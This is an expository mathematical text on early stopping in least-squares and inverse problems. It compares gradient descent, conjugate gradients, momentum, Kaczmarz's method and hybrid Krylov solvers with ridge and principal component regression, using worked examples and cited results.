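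Advani and Saxe nevertheless argue that the best stopping time in their model grows roughly as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and their calculations support this. Their result differs because most of the singular values in their model lie within a narrow range, so the formula for one direction is nearly right for the whole problem. The logarithm fits least well when the numbers of measurements and coefficients are equal and the singular values spread out towards zero. In the published version of their paper, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, training also has to run longest when the two numbers are close to equal.

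In a tomography test, Elfving and colleagues reconstructed a simulated 63-by-63-pixel cross-section of a head from 1,376 measurements, with noise of up to 8 per cent of the data. They did not generate the data with the matrix used for reconstruction, which avoids the "inverse crime". As expected, the error reached its minimum in fewer steps when there was more noise. The step size strongly affected the number of steps needed but, except at the largest setting, hardly changed the lowest error. This is consistent with the error depending mainly on the training time ηk.

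More data has a similar effect to less noise. Ten times as many measurements of the same kind make every σ_i² about ten times larger. This lowers both the best training time t and the largest permitted step size, but in practice the number of steps matters. With a step size of 1/σ_1², the best number of steps along the direction that started with σ_i² = 0.01 rises from 22 to 125 with ten times the data, and to 326 with a hundred times. For the four directions together, ten times the data has the same effect on the reconstruction error as cutting the noise variance to a tenth, so the best number of steps rises from about 22 to about 105.

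This calculation keeps the number of directions fixed, but when there are more coefficients than measurements, each new measurement usually adds another direction, often with a small singular value. Cheng analyses inputs with infinitely many features whose variances decay as a power law. If the variance of feature i is i^{−1.2}, the number of steps needed to fit most of the sample's directions grows as n^{1.2}, where n is the number of measurements. This is much faster than logarithmic growth, and doubling the data multiplies the number of steps by about 2.3.

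### Bounds on the noise error

The exact formula for the noise error requires all the singular values, which are rarely available for a large problem. Elfving and colleagues derived a bound that needs only the step size, the number of steps and the size of the noise. After k steps, gradient descent has multiplied the noise coordinate e_i by

(1 − (1 − ησ_i²)^k)/σ_i

This multiplier is small for tiny singular values and close to 1/σ_i for large ones, and Elfving and colleagues proved that it has a single peak between them. With more steps, the peak grows and moves towards smaller singular values, so the noise error can keep growing long after the solver has fitted the main directions.

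For a long run with step size at most 1/σ_1², the peak lies near σ² = 1.26/t and its height is about 0.64√t. The noise can at worst lie entirely along the direction at the peak, so the size of the noise error, before squaring, is at most about

0.64√t ‖e‖

Elfving and colleagues also quote an older bound, √t ‖e‖ in this notation, from a textbook by Engl, Hanke and Neubauer. The new bound is about a third lower. Under both bounds, the squared noise error grows at most in proportion to t. If the noise is half as large, training can run four times as long before the bound reaches the same value.

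Both bounds are loose. At t = 22 in the four-direction example, the expected squared noise error is 0.133, while the newer bound gives 0.36 and the older one 0.88. The bounds are larger because they must hold for the worst possible arrangement of the noise, whereas random noise spreads over all four directions. They also keep growing with t, although the true noise error levels off at its least-squares value.

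Elfving and colleagues used their analysis to choose shrinking step sizes meant to limit the noise error. For one of their two schedules, they estimate that the noise error stays below √2‖e‖/σ_1 at every step. They call the argument heuristic because it assumes that the step size changes slowly, and they leave a rigorous bound as an open problem. They also prove that the schedule converges to the least-squares solution. In a badly conditioned problem, the estimate therefore cannot hold indefinitely, because the noise error in that solution along the last direction alone is |e_r|/σ_r, which is usually much larger than the estimated bound.

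The schedules can still be useful because they greatly delay the rise. The steps shrink roughly as 1/k, so the total training time grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. In the tomography tests, the error stayed almost constant after its minimum, so the choice of stopping point mattered much less. But with only 1 per cent noise, the schedules took longer to reach the minimum than a well-chosen fixed step size.

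### Fresh data at every step

So far, the solver has used the same noisy measurements at every step. The noise coordinate e_i never changes, so each step moves the guess closer to the same wrong value, c_i + e_i/σ_i. Advani and Saxe contrast this with online learning, which uses each example only once. Each new example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test error itself, so they conclude that training for too long is impossible in that setting.

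Suppose the photographer takes a new picture of the same scene through the same lens before every step. The noise then pushes the guess in a different direction each time, and much of it cancels. After k steps, the expected squared error along v_i is

b_i + (c_i² − b_i)(1 − ησ_i²)^{2k}, where b_i = ητ²/(2 − ησ_i²)

The error moves from c_i² towards b_i without reversing direction. For small step sizes, b_i is about ητ²/2. This has no σ_i² in the denominator, so small singular values no longer magnify the noise. In the four-direction example with a step size of 1, the error falls along every direction and the total approaches 0.025. With a single picture, the total ends at 11.11.

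The error can still rise slightly if the steps are large. It grows along directions where c_i² is less than b_i, because the random pushes there are larger than the signal. This rise shrinks in proportion to the step size and disappears under gradient flow.

Using a fresh picture at each step also provides more data. A thousand steps use a thousand pictures, and averaging them before solving the least-squares problem exactly would give an error of only 0.011. Random batches from a fixed set of examples don't provide the same benefit once training reuses those examples. Advani and Saxe point out that neural networks are typically trained with many passes through one dataset, which lets them fit its particular noise.

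## Conjugate gradients, momentum and row-by-row solvers

Gradient descent can take thousands of steps to fit the useful directions of a badly conditioned problem, so large problems usually need a faster solver. Faster solvers also semiconverge, but they reach their lowest error in fewer steps, and that minimum is easier to miss.

### The best guess in a growing subspace

Starting from zero, the first step of gradient descent gives a multiple of Xᵀy. The second step adds a multiple of (XᵀX)Xᵀy, and after k steps the guess is a weighted sum of

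Xᵀy, (XᵀX)Xᵀy, …, (XᵀX)^{k−1}Xᵀy

The weighted sums of these k vectors form a Krylov subspace, which usually gains one dimension with each step. The step size fixes the weights in gradient descent. Conjugate gradients for least squares (CGLS) instead uses the weights that minimize training error, so after the same number of steps its training error is never higher than gradient descent's, whatever the step size.

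CGLS combines the new gradient with its previous direction so that each step's change to the predictions is at right angles to all earlier changes. No step undoes the progress of another, so CGLS doesn't have to search the whole subspace each time. Each step needs one multiplication by X and one by Xᵀ, as in gradient descent.

LSQR computes the same guesses in exact arithmetic, but it does so by building perpendicular unit vectors q_1, …, q_k that span the Krylov subspace and a matrix B_k that describes how X acts on them. B_k has k + 1 rows and k columns, with nonzero entries on only two diagonals. LSQR solves the small least-squares problem with matrix B_k and data (‖y‖, 0, …, 0), then uses the solution's entries as weights on q_1, …, q_k to form the guess. Statisticians call this method partial least squares.

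CGLS reaches the exact least-squares solution in at most as many steps as there are distinct singular values, which is two for the two-pixel camera. The first step gives brightnesses of 8.05 and 7.95, and the second gives 13 and 3. The reconstruction error rises from 7.6 to 18, and CGLS never produces the nearly perfect guess that gradient descent reaches at step 51.

### Ritz values

Multiplying by XᵀX multiplies the coordinate along v_i by σ_i². Any guess in the Krylov subspace therefore has a filter factor that is a polynomial in σ_i². It is zero at σ_i² = 0, so one can write it as

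1 − (1 − σ_i²/θ_1)(1 − σ_i²/θ_2)…(1 − σ_i²/θ_k)

For gradient descent with a fixed step size, every θ_j equals 1/η, which gives the filter factor 1 − (1 − ησ_i²)^k. For CGLS, the θ_j are the Ritz values, the squared singular values of B_k, which approximate those of X. *Hybrid CG-Tikhonov is a filtration of the CG Lanczos vectors* (Gerth and Soodhalter, 2025) points out that the filter factor equals 1 at each Ritz value. A direction is therefore fully fitted once a Ritz value converges to its σ_i².

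CGLS places the Ritz values where they minimise the training error, the sum over directions of

y_i²(1 − σ_i²/θ_1)²…(1 − σ_i²/θ_k)²

The first Ritz values are usually close to the largest squared singular values, for two reasons. The data coordinates y_i tend to be largest there, so leaving those directions unfitted would add the most to the residual. The product also equals 1 at σ_i² = 0 and changes little nearby, but at large σ_i² it can become huge unless a Ritz value is close.

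The table shows CGLS on the earlier four-direction example, where σ_i² is 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The noise coordinate e_i is 0.1, one standard deviation, in every direction.

| Step | Smallest Ritz value | Filter factors, from largest σ_i² to smallest | Training error | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.42 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01, 0.10, 0.01, 0.001 | 0.17 | 1.01 |
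| 2 | 0.099 | 1.00, 1.01, 0.11, 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.0095 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.05, 0.12 | 0.008 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 11.11 |

Each conjugate gradient step adds a Ritz value near the next squared singular value. The third step brings in the direction with σ_i² = 0.01, where the noise is stronger than the signal, so the reconstruction error rises.

A filter factor exceeds 1 when σ_i² lies above an odd number of Ritz values, because an odd number of factors in the product are then negative. At step 3, for example, σ_i² = 0.01 lies just above the smallest Ritz value, 0.0095, so CGLS overshoots the least-squares value of that component by 5 per cent.

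The filter also depends on the noise, because the y_i determine the Ritz values. With the same matrix and true coefficients, changing every noise coordinate from 0.1 to −0.1 would raise the filter factor for σ_i² = 0.01 at step 3 from 1.05 to 1.35. The filter factors of gradient descent would not change.

Because of this dependence, the earlier proof of semiconvergence, which averaged over the noise with the filter held fixed, no longer applies. In *Early stopping for conjugate gradients in statistical inverse problems*, Hucker and Reiß (2024) replace it with a bound that holds for each draw of the noise. The squared error in predicting the noise-free training outputs is at most twice the sum of two terms. The first behaves like noise error and grows steadily from zero, while the second behaves like approximation error and has an upper bound that falls to zero.

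### An earlier minimum and a steeper rise

For a very small singular value, the CGLS filter factor is roughly

σ_i²(1/θ_1 + 1/θ_2 + … + 1/θ_k)

The corresponding expression for gradient descent is tσ_i², so the sum of the reciprocals of the Ritz values corresponds to the training time t. In the table, this sum is 1, 11, 116 and 1,111 after the four steps. Each new Ritz value is about a tenth of the last, so each step multiplies the effective training time by about ten.

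A small mistake in stopping CGLS can therefore increase the error a lot. On the same data, gradient flow has its lowest reconstruction error, 0.08, near t = 22, and the error stays below twice that value from about t = 10 to t = 64. CGLS jumps from t = 11 to t = 116. Its lowest error is 0.24, and one more step makes the error more than five times larger. The comparison somewhat favors gradient flow, because the noise in this example puts every least-squares coefficient beyond the true one, so each coefficient passes through its true value on the way to its least-squares value.

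With hundreds of closely spaced singular values, CGLS takes finer steps and loses less accuracy. Hucker, Reiß and Stark (2025), in *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression*, proved that the lowest expected prediction error of CGLS on the training inputs is at most a constant times that of gradient flow. The constant depends on the singular values and is at least 25.9. As the number of features grows, it stays bounded if σ_i falls as a power of i faster than i^{−1/2}, but it can grow without limit if the decay is slower.

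The bound is very loose compared with the experimental results. In 1,000 simulated datasets with 400 measurements and 500 features, conjugate gradients reached a lowest error only slightly above that of gradient descent, in far fewer steps. The second experiment was to predict how much riboflavin a bacterium produces from the activity of 142 genes, with 50 training and 21 test examples. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, conjugate gradients had the lowest minimum error. Both experiments included a small ridge penalty. Without it, the riboflavin curves were similar but had a more pronounced U shape.

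A tomography test by Cools, Ghysels and colleagues (2013), in *A multi-level preconditioned Krylov method*, gives an idea of the difference in speed. They reconstructed an image of 160 by 160 pixels from 64,000 simulated measurements, with random errors of up to 1 per cent of the largest measurement. The error was lowest after

- 3,000 iterations of SIRT, a form of gradient descent with rescaled rows and columns
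- 100 iterations of BiCGStab, a Krylov solver related to conjugate gradients
- 14 iterations of BiCGStab with a preconditioner based on wavelets.

Stopping ten iterations late lengthens the SIRT run by 0.3 per cent and the preconditioned run by 71 per cent. None of the three solvers is CGLS, and BiCGStab does not minimise the training error at each step, so the numbers illustrate Krylov solvers in general.

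The time per iteration also differs between methods. In a timed version of the test with a small penalty, 100 iterations of BiCGStab took 9.35 seconds and 14 preconditioned iterations took 5.44 seconds, so each preconditioned iteration took about four times as long. The resulting images had errors of 10.7 and 10.8 per cent. SIRT still had an error of 13.9 per cent after 1,000 iterations and 81 seconds.

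### When LSQR matches the best truncated solution

The truncated singular value decomposition is a natural standard for judging LSQR. It fits the first k_0 singular directions completely and leaves out the rest, with k_0 chosen to minimize the reconstruction error. In 1979 Björck and Eldén wrote that more research was needed to tell for which problems conjugate gradients would work. In *The Regularization Theory of the Krylov Iterative Solvers*, Jia (2016) made this question precise by asking when the best LSQR iterate is at least as accurate as the best truncated solution. Jia calls this case full regularization and any other case partial regularization.

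The answer depends on how fast the singular values decay:

| Type of problem | Decay of σ_j | Best LSQR guess |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill-posed | ρ^{−j}, with ρ > 1 | Full regularization if ρ is suitably large |
| Moderately ill-posed | j^{−α}, with α > 1 | Full regularization if α is suitably large |
| Mildly ill-posed | j^{−α}, with α between ½ and 1 | Generally only partial regularization |

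The proof compares the Krylov subspace with the space spanned by the first k singular directions. For severely ill-posed problems under the power-law Picard model, the tangent of the largest angle between the two is at most about

(σ_{k+1}/σ_k)^{2+ζ}

while the signal still dominates the data. If each singular value is a tenth of the one before and ζ = 1, the bound is about 0.001, so LSQR works in almost the same space as the truncated solution. Once noise dominates, the exponent drops to 1 and the bound rises to about 0.1.

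When the singular values decay slowly, neighbouring ones are almost equal and the Krylov subspace mixes their directions. A small Ritz value can then appear before LSQR has captured all k_0 useful directions. This Ritz value magnifies the noise and pushes the filter factors of some noisy directions above 1, so the error starts to rise while useful signal is still missing.

*The Krylov Subspaces, Low Rank Approximations and Ritz Values of LSQR* (Jia, 2020) extended the positive results to matrices with repeated singular values, which occur in deblurring two-dimensional images. Both papers rely on the Picard condition. The positive results don't cover X-ray tomography, which *A Twin Error Gauge for Kaczmarz's Iterations* (van Lith, Hansen and Hochstenbach, 2019) describes as mildly ill-posed.

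Partial regularization can still give a good result. Hucker and Reiß proved that when the singular values decay as a power law with an exponent above ½, the error of the best conjugate gradient iterate falls at the best possible rate as the noise shrinks. That range includes Jia's mildly ill-posed problems. The results are compatible because the rate doesn't depend on constant factors, while Jia requires LSQR to do at least as well as truncation on the problem at hand.

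### Momentum

Momentum speeds up gradient descent by adding a fraction m of the previous move to each new one:

w_{k+1} = w_k + ηXᵀ(y − Xw_k) + m(w_k − w_{k−1})

Along a singular direction, the guess now behaves like a weight on a spring with friction. In the limit of small steps, its coordinate a follows

a″ + μa′ + σ_i²a = σ_i y_i

where the primes are derivatives with respect to T = k√η and the friction μ is (1 − m)/√η. The weight starts at rest and accelerates at the rate σ_i y_i, so at first a is about σ_i y_i T²/2. The filter factor is then about ησ_i²k²/2, compared with ησ_i²k for gradient descent. The effective training time grows as the square of the number of steps.

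With a fixed m, this phase lasts only about 1/(1 − m) steps. After that, damping balances the gradient along slow directions, and momentum acts like gradient descent with a step size of η/(1 − m). For m = 0.9, this is ten times faster than gradient descent with step size η.

In Nesterov acceleration, a variant that evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current guess, the friction falls as 3/T. The filter factor then keeps growing quadratically, as about ησ_i²k²/8, until the direction is nearly fitted. A direction that takes 10,000 steps to fit with gradient descent takes about 280 with Nesterov acceleration.

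The lowest error comes correspondingly sooner, and the stopping point has to be chosen more precisely. In the four-direction example, stopping gradient flow too early or too late by a factor of about 4.5 roughly doubled the expected error. If the training time grows as k², where k is the number of steps, missing the best k by a factor of only about 2.1 has the same effect.

When friction is below 2σ_i, the coordinate overshoots and swings back. With η = 1 and m = 0.9, the filter factor for σ_i² = 1 is 1, 1.9, 1.81 and 0.92 over the first four steps. For Nesterov acceleration with small steps, the filter factor peaks at 1.13 and then oscillates around 1 with shrinking swings. Unlike the CGLS filter, these filters do not depend on the data, so the error still splits into approximation error and noise error. But the approximation error can rise temporarily, and the total error may have more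 than one local minimum. The textbook *Rank-Deficient and Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* shows a noise-free test in which the error of the ν-method, a related accelerated solver, rises and falls. CGLS converged much faster in the same test.

Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, solved the spring equation when friction exceeds 2σ_i in every direction, so nothing oscillates. They matched momentum at time T to ridge regression with a penalty of 2/T², and stated that momentum's expected reconstruction error is at most 1.54 times that of ridge.

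That bound fails for some friction settings above the threshold. In a single noise-free direction with σ_i = 1, μ = 3 and T = 5, momentum leaves 17 per cent of the signal unfitted and the matching ridge solution leaves 7 per cent, so momentum's squared error is 5.5 times as large. The match comes from the early phase, when the training time grows as T², and strong friction ends that phase quickly. A single friction setting can be at the threshold for only one singular value, so the friction is stronger than necessary for all the smaller ones.

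### Kaczmarz's method

Kaczmarz's method, from 1937, uses one measurement at a time. If x_jᵀ is row j of the matrix, the update is

w ← w + ω(y_j − x_jᵀw)x_j/‖x_j‖²

With the relaxation parameter ω set to 1, the new guess satisfies equation j exactly. The next update usually introduces a small error in that equation. A sweep through all the rows takes about as much computation as one step of gradient descent. *Survey of a class of iterative row-action methods* (Ferreira, Acebrón and Monteiro, 2024) notes that the method can run while a scanner is still collecting data, and on datasets too large to store.

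On the two-pixel camera with ω = 1, the reconstruction error is 2.6 after one sweep and reaches its minimum of 0.18 after nine. It rises to 12 by sweep 51, the iteration count at which gradient descent does best. Van Lith and colleagues describe the same contrast in tomography. The error of Landweber iteration and similar solvers is so flat near its minimum that a few hundred extra iterations often make little difference, while Kaczmarz's method gives good results only over a fairly narrow range of iterations.

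A sweep of Kaczmarz's method doesn't treat the singular directions separately, because each update depends on the rows before it. The method therefore has no filter factors. Van Lith and colleagues instead measure the effect of the noise by the distance between the run on noisy data and a hypothetical run on noise-free data. This distance grows as the sweeps continue, like the noise error of gradient descent.

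One can write a whole sweep as

w_{k+1} = w_k + XᵀL⁻¹(y − Xw_k)

where L is a lower triangular matrix. Its diagonal holds the numbers ‖x_j‖²/ω, and below the diagonal are the products x_jᵀx_l of different rows. When ω is small, the diagonal dominates and a sweep becomes a small step of gradient descent on rows rescaled to unit length. A small relaxation parameter thus gives up some speed in return for more uniform treatment of the measurements. Any fixed ω between 0 and 2 gives convergence, but with contradictory measurements the limit depends on ω and on the order of the rows, and need not be the least-squares solution.

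Choosing rows at random often helps when neighbouring rows are nearly parallel. If the probability of choosing a row is proportional to its squared length, the expected squared distance from the least-squares solution w_LS after k row updates is at most

(1 − σ_r²/Σ_iσ_i²)^k ‖w_LS‖² + ‖y − Xw_LS‖²/σ_r²

The second term does not shrink, because each update moves the guess towards satisfying a different noisy equation. With σ_r² = 0.001, this term is a thousand times the training error of the least-squares solution, so the bound gives little information about ill-posed problems. These methods are closely related to stochastic gradient descent.

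In tests on large, dense random systems, Ferreira and colleagues found that CGLS outperformed every variant of Kaczmarz's method when the equations were inconsistent. They were trying to reach the least-squares solution, so their tests don't show which solver comes closest to the true solution when stopped early.

### Hybrid methods

A hybrid method runs a Krylov solver but adds a penalty to the small problem at each step. In hybrid LSQR, the weights z of the vectors q_1, …, q_k minimise

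‖B_k z − (‖y‖, 0, …, 0)‖² + λ‖z‖²

The q_j are perpendicular unit vectors, so ‖z‖ equals the size of the guess. At a Ritz value θ, the filter factor is now θ/(θ + λ) instead of 1. The guess therefore still includes nearly all of a direction whose Ritz value is far above λ, but very little of one whose Ritz value is far below λ.

For a fixed λ, the iterates converge to the ridge solution with that penalty instead of the least-squares solution. On the data in the CGLS table, a penalty of 0.02 lowers the final reconstruction error from 11.11 to 0.02. This result is unusually good because the noise in this example makes every coefficient too large, and the penalty corrects this by shrinking them. A penalty of 0.001 is too weak and leaves a final error of 3.2, well above the 0.24 that plain CGLS reaches at step 2. When Cools and colleagues added well-chosen penalties to the full equations in their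 tomography test, the error no longer rose after the step where it had been lowest without them.

Gerth and Soodhalter describe the penalty as a gradual form of stopping. They write both the plain and the penalised guess as sums over the q_j, and show that the penalty multiplies each term by a factor that shrinks as λ grows, and shrinks faster for later terms. In their experiments, good penalties damped the later vectors appropriately.

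A hybrid method makes the number of steps less critical, but it still requires a choice of λ. Trying many values takes little computation because the small problem's matrix, B_k, has only as many columns as there have been steps. *Randomized Krylov methods for inverse problems* (2025) points out that its hybrid solvers can adjust the penalty as they run, which is harder in methods that build the penalty in from the start.

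Jia argues that a near-optimal penalty is hard to find this way and that the small problems may not satisfy the Picard condition even when the original problem does. Jia sees no need for a hybrid when LSQR already has full regularization.

Changing λ along the way also takes more memory. Plain CGLS keeps only a few vectors, but changing λ generally means keeping all the q_j, because the search directions of conjugate gradients are different for each penalty. For a three-dimensional scan with a billion voxels, each vector takes 8 gigabytes in double precision, so 50 steps would need 400 gigabytes. Rounding errors also keep the q_j from staying perpendicular to one another, which can slow convergence and make the noise grow irregularly. Correcting each new vector so that it is perpendicular to all the earlier ones prevents this, but the work grows as the square of the number of steps. Li (2022),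 in *Double precision is not necessary for LSQR*, showed that single precision, which halves the storage, loses no accuracy in the final result unless the noise is extremely small.

Recent work extends hybrid methods to problems that standard LSQR does not handle well. Tomography programs often replace Xᵀ with a faster approximation, and CGLS then loses its guarantee of the lowest training error. *Hybrid ABBA-GMRES for Unmatched Backprojectors in Large Scale X-Ray Computerized Tomography* (2026) adds the penalty to solvers designed for this case to reduce semiconvergence and reliance on stopping rules. *Fast Flexible LSQR with a Hybrid Variant for Efficient Large-Scale Regularization* (2025) lets the preconditioner change from step to step but must store all previous update vectors. *Flexible inner-product free Krylov methods for inverse problems* (2025) avoids inner products between long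 vectors, which can be slow when many processors share the work.

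## Early stopping compared with ridge and principal component regression

Early stopping limits the noise error by leaving weak singular directions mostly unfitted. Ridge regression does the same with a penalty, and principal component regression does it with a threshold. All three methods multiply the least-squares coordinate y_i/σ_i by a filter factor, so comparing them means comparing how that factor depends on σ_i.

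Ridge regression minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

which gives the filter factor σ_i²/(σ_i² + λ). Principal component regression is another name for the truncated singular value decomposition, here with a threshold on σ_i² as the cut-off. The table sets the training time to t = 1/λ and the threshold to λ, and shows the filter factors for directions of different strength.

| Method | Filter factor | σ² = 0.1λ | σ² = 0.5λ | σ² = 2λ | σ² = 10λ |
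|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1 − exp(−tσ²) | 0.095 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.99995 |
| Ridge | σ²/(σ² + λ) | 0.091 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Principal components | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient flow and ridge nearly agree along weak directions, because both factors are close to σ²/λ. They differ along strong directions. At σ² = 10λ, ridge leaves 9 per cent of the least-squares value unfitted, while gradient flow leaves 0.005 per cent.

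### Why t = 1/λ is the natural match

Ridge is an average of gradient flow over random stopping times. Suppose the stopping time has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. The average filter factor is then

∫ λ exp(−λt)(1 − exp(−tσ²)) dt = σ²/(σ² + λ)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, credits this identity to Tibshirani and gives it a physical reading. If gradient flow jumps back to zero at random moments, at a rate of λ per unit of time, its long-run average position is the ridge solution. Among all distributions of the waiting time between jumps, only the exponential one reproduces ridge for every singular value.

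The average also explains why ridge makes slow progress along strong directions. Some of the random stopping times are very short, and in those runs even the coefficient along the strongest direction is far from its least-squares value.

One can also write gradient flow as a kind of ridge regression. Ali and colleagues show that the guess at time t minimises the squared misfit plus a separate penalty on each direction, which in this notation is

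σ_i²/(exp(tσ_i²) − 1)

The ridge penalty equivalent to early stopping is about 1/t, the matching ridge penalty, along a very weak direction and practically zero along a strong one. In the four-direction example at t = 22, the penalties are 0.045 and 0.041 along the two weakest directions, 0.012 along the next and less than a billionth along the strongest.

### The 1.69 bound

Ali and colleagues proved that, at t = 1/λ, the expected reconstruction error of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. The bound holds at every t, for any data matrix and any true coefficients. The proof needs two inequalities. Let x = tσ² = σ²/λ. Gradient flow leaves a fraction exp(−x) of the signal unfitted and ridge leaves 1/(1 + x). Since exp(x) is at least 1 + x,

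exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x)

so the approximation error of gradient flow never exceeds that of ridge. The noise error depends on the fitted fractions, for which

1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985 · x/(1 + x)

The constant is the largest value of the ratio between the two sides, which a numerical search finds near x = 1.79. Squaring it gives 1.6862. Along any direction, the error of gradient flow is therefore at most

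c_i²/(1 + x)² + 1.6862(τ²/σ_i²) · x²/(1 + x)²

In each direction, the error of early stopping is at most 1.6862 times the error of ridge, and summing over the directions completes the proof. The same argument covers predictions on the training inputs, because only the weight of each direction changes.

The factor applies only to the noise error, so gradient flow can approach the bound only where noise dominates. In the four-direction example, this happens long after the best stopping time. The ratio of gradient flow's error to ridge's peaks at 1.57 near t = 1,900, where the errors are 8.34 and 5.31. At t = 22, gradient flow has the lower error, 0.316 against 0.371 for ridge.

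The proof does not work for the test error on new inputs, because that error also contains products of errors along different directions. Ali and colleagues recovered the 1.69 bound only as an average over random true coefficients with mean zero, equal variance and no correlation. They left open whether it holds for fixed true coefficients.

Under the same assumption about the coefficients, they also compared the two methods at their best settings. If each coefficient has variance v, the ideal filter factor along direction i is vσ_i²/(vσ_i² + τ²), which is the ridge filter with λ = τ²/v. A single penalty is therefore ideal for every direction, and no stopping time can do better. At t = v/τ², gradient flow has at most 1.22 times the error of this ideal ridge, so the same bound holds at its best stopping time.

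The actual gap is usually much smaller. Ali and colleagues calculated that, with 500 measurements and 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, the lowest error of gradient flow was 0.36 per cent above that of ridge. When they matched solutions by their length ‖w‖ instead of by t = 1/λ, the errors differed by at most 0.5 per cent along the whole path. They had no theory to explain this closer match.

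### Saturation

Ridge's error can be arbitrarily many times larger than gradient flow's, because ridge fits strong directions so slowly. Halving the ridge penalty λ roughly halves the unfitted fraction of a strong direction, whereas doubling the gradient flow time t squares it. If nearly all the signal lies in strong directions, ridge needs a small penalty to recover it accurately, but a small penalty also lets in noise along the weak directions. Beyond a certain point, called saturation, concentrating the signal further in strong directions no longer makes ridge's error fall faster as data accumulate.

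A variant of the four-direction example illustrates the problem. It keeps the singular values and the noise variance of 0.01 but puts all of the signal in the strongest direction, with a coefficient of 1. The best stopping time for gradient flow is then about t = 3, with a reconstruction error of 0.019. The best ridge penalty is about 0.15, which leaves 13 per cent of the signal unfitted and gives an error of 0.045. If the coefficient is 10 instead, the best stopping time increases only to about t = 5.2, and the error rises to 0.032. The best ridge penalty falls to about 0.029, and the error rises to 0.226, seven times that of gradient flow.

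Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, give the corresponding rates for large samples. In their model, feature i has variance of order i^{−a}, with a above 1, and a number r describes how strongly the signal concentrates in the high-variance features. A very smooth signal has a large r. With n measurements and a well-chosen stopping time, the test error of gradient descent above the unavoidable noise shrinks as

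n^{−2ar/(1+2ar)}

and no method has a better worst-case rate. Ridge achieves the same rate up to r = 1. For larger r its worst-case error shrinks no faster than n^{−2a/(1+2a)}, however well one chooses the penalty.

With a = 2 and r = 3, the exponents are −0.92 for gradient descent and −0.80 for ridge. At a million measurements, this is a difference of a factor of about 5.5 if the constants are equal. Even for extremely smooth signals, the factor in this model stays below the cube root of n.

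Repeating ridge regression reduces saturation. Each round penalises the distance from the previous solution instead of from zero, so p rounds with penalty λ leave a fraction (λ/(σ² + λ))^p unfitted. Ordinary ridge is the case p = 1. With λ = p/t, this fraction approaches exp(−tσ²) as p grows, which is the fraction that gradient flow leaves unfitted at time t.

### Gradient descent is never much worse than ridge

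Wu and colleagues also answered, up to a constant, the question that Ali and colleagues had left open. For every problem in their class and any ridge penalty, some stopping time gives gradient descent a test error, above the unavoidable noise, of at most a constant times that of ridge. Because ridge saturates, gradient descent can be better by a factor that is a power of n, but with a suitable stopping time it is worse by at most a constant factor.

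This more general result gives a less informative bound. The constant may exceed 1.69, and it grows with the signal-to-noise ratio that the class allows. For new inputs, the proof also requires the features to be independent after rescaling and rotation, without heavy tails. The short argument for a fixed data matrix does not need these conditions.

Neither gradient descent nor single-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a form of online learning, is better in every case. SGD takes only one step per measurement, so the sample size limits its training time. It does worse than gradient descent when much of the signal lies in low-variance features. With a = 3 and r = 0.1, the error of SGD shrinks as n^{−0.2}, apart from logarithmic factors, while that of gradient descent shrinks as n^{−0.375}.

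To show that the reverse can happen, Wu and colleagues constructed a problem with one useful feature, of variance n^{−0.9}, and at least n² useless ones whose variances add up to about 1. There are so many useless features that each measurement's combination of them barely overlaps with any other's. Gradient descent repeatedly uses the same measurements, and partly fits each one through its combination of useless features instead of through the useful feature. This acts like a ridge penalty that no amount of training removes. Even without noise, the error of gradient descent falls no faster than n^{−0.2}, whereas that of SGD falls as log n/n.

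This advantage appears only with enormous samples. With a million noise-free measurements, gradient descent run to convergence misses about 4 per cent of the signal's variance in this problem, while SGD with the shrinking steps the theorem prescribes still misses about 75 per cent. The construction also depends on a large mass of weak features, the same condition that permits benign overfitting, where a model fits the noise exactly with little harm. Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent is never worse than SGD by more than a constant when the feature variances decay quickly and there is no such mass, as under a power law with an exponent above 1.

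### Principal components against every monotone filter

Despite its sharp threshold, principal component regression is, up to a constant, at least as good as any filter that lies between 0 and 1 and never decreases as σ² grows (Kim, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*). This class includes ridge, gradient flow, and gradient descent with small steps. It generally excludes momentum, whose filter factors overshoot and oscillate, and it excludes SGD, which has no filter factors of this kind.

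In the proof for a fixed data matrix, we round any filter in the class by fitting a direction completely if its filter factor exceeds one half and dropping it otherwise. Because the filter never decreases as σ² grows, the rounded version is a threshold on σ². Rounding up from more than one half to 1 multiplies the noise error by less than 4 and removes the approximation error. Rounding down from one half or less to 0 multiplies the approximation error by at most 4 and removes the noise error. The total error after rounding is therefore at most 4 times that of the original filter.

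Kim and colleagues extended the result to test error on new inputs, under conditions much like those of Wu and colleagues and with an unspecified constant. They also constructed a problem in which the best threshold beats gradient descent and ridge by a factor of order √n. The problem has one strong direction, a weak direction that carries some signal, and about √n slightly weaker directions that carry none. A smooth filter cannot fit the useful weak direction without also fitting much of the noise in the signal-free ones. With 10,000 measurements, there are about 100 signal-free directions. If the noise variance is 1, fitting them all would add an error of about 0.01, and leaving out the weak signal would add the same amount. A threshold just above the signal-free directions avoids both errors, and its own error is of order 1/n.

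The construction shows how much a sharp cut-off can help, but only when the signal happens to end exactly where a gap in the singular values begins, and one can find that gap. If the signal fades gradually across directions with similar singular values, there is no good place to put the cut-off.

### Differences within a constant factor

Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, appear to contradict Wu and colleagues. They find that gradient descent with the right penalty can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error, while gradient descent without a penalty cannot, even when stopped optimally. They assume that the true coefficients are random with equal variance, in which case one ridge penalty is ideal for every direction.

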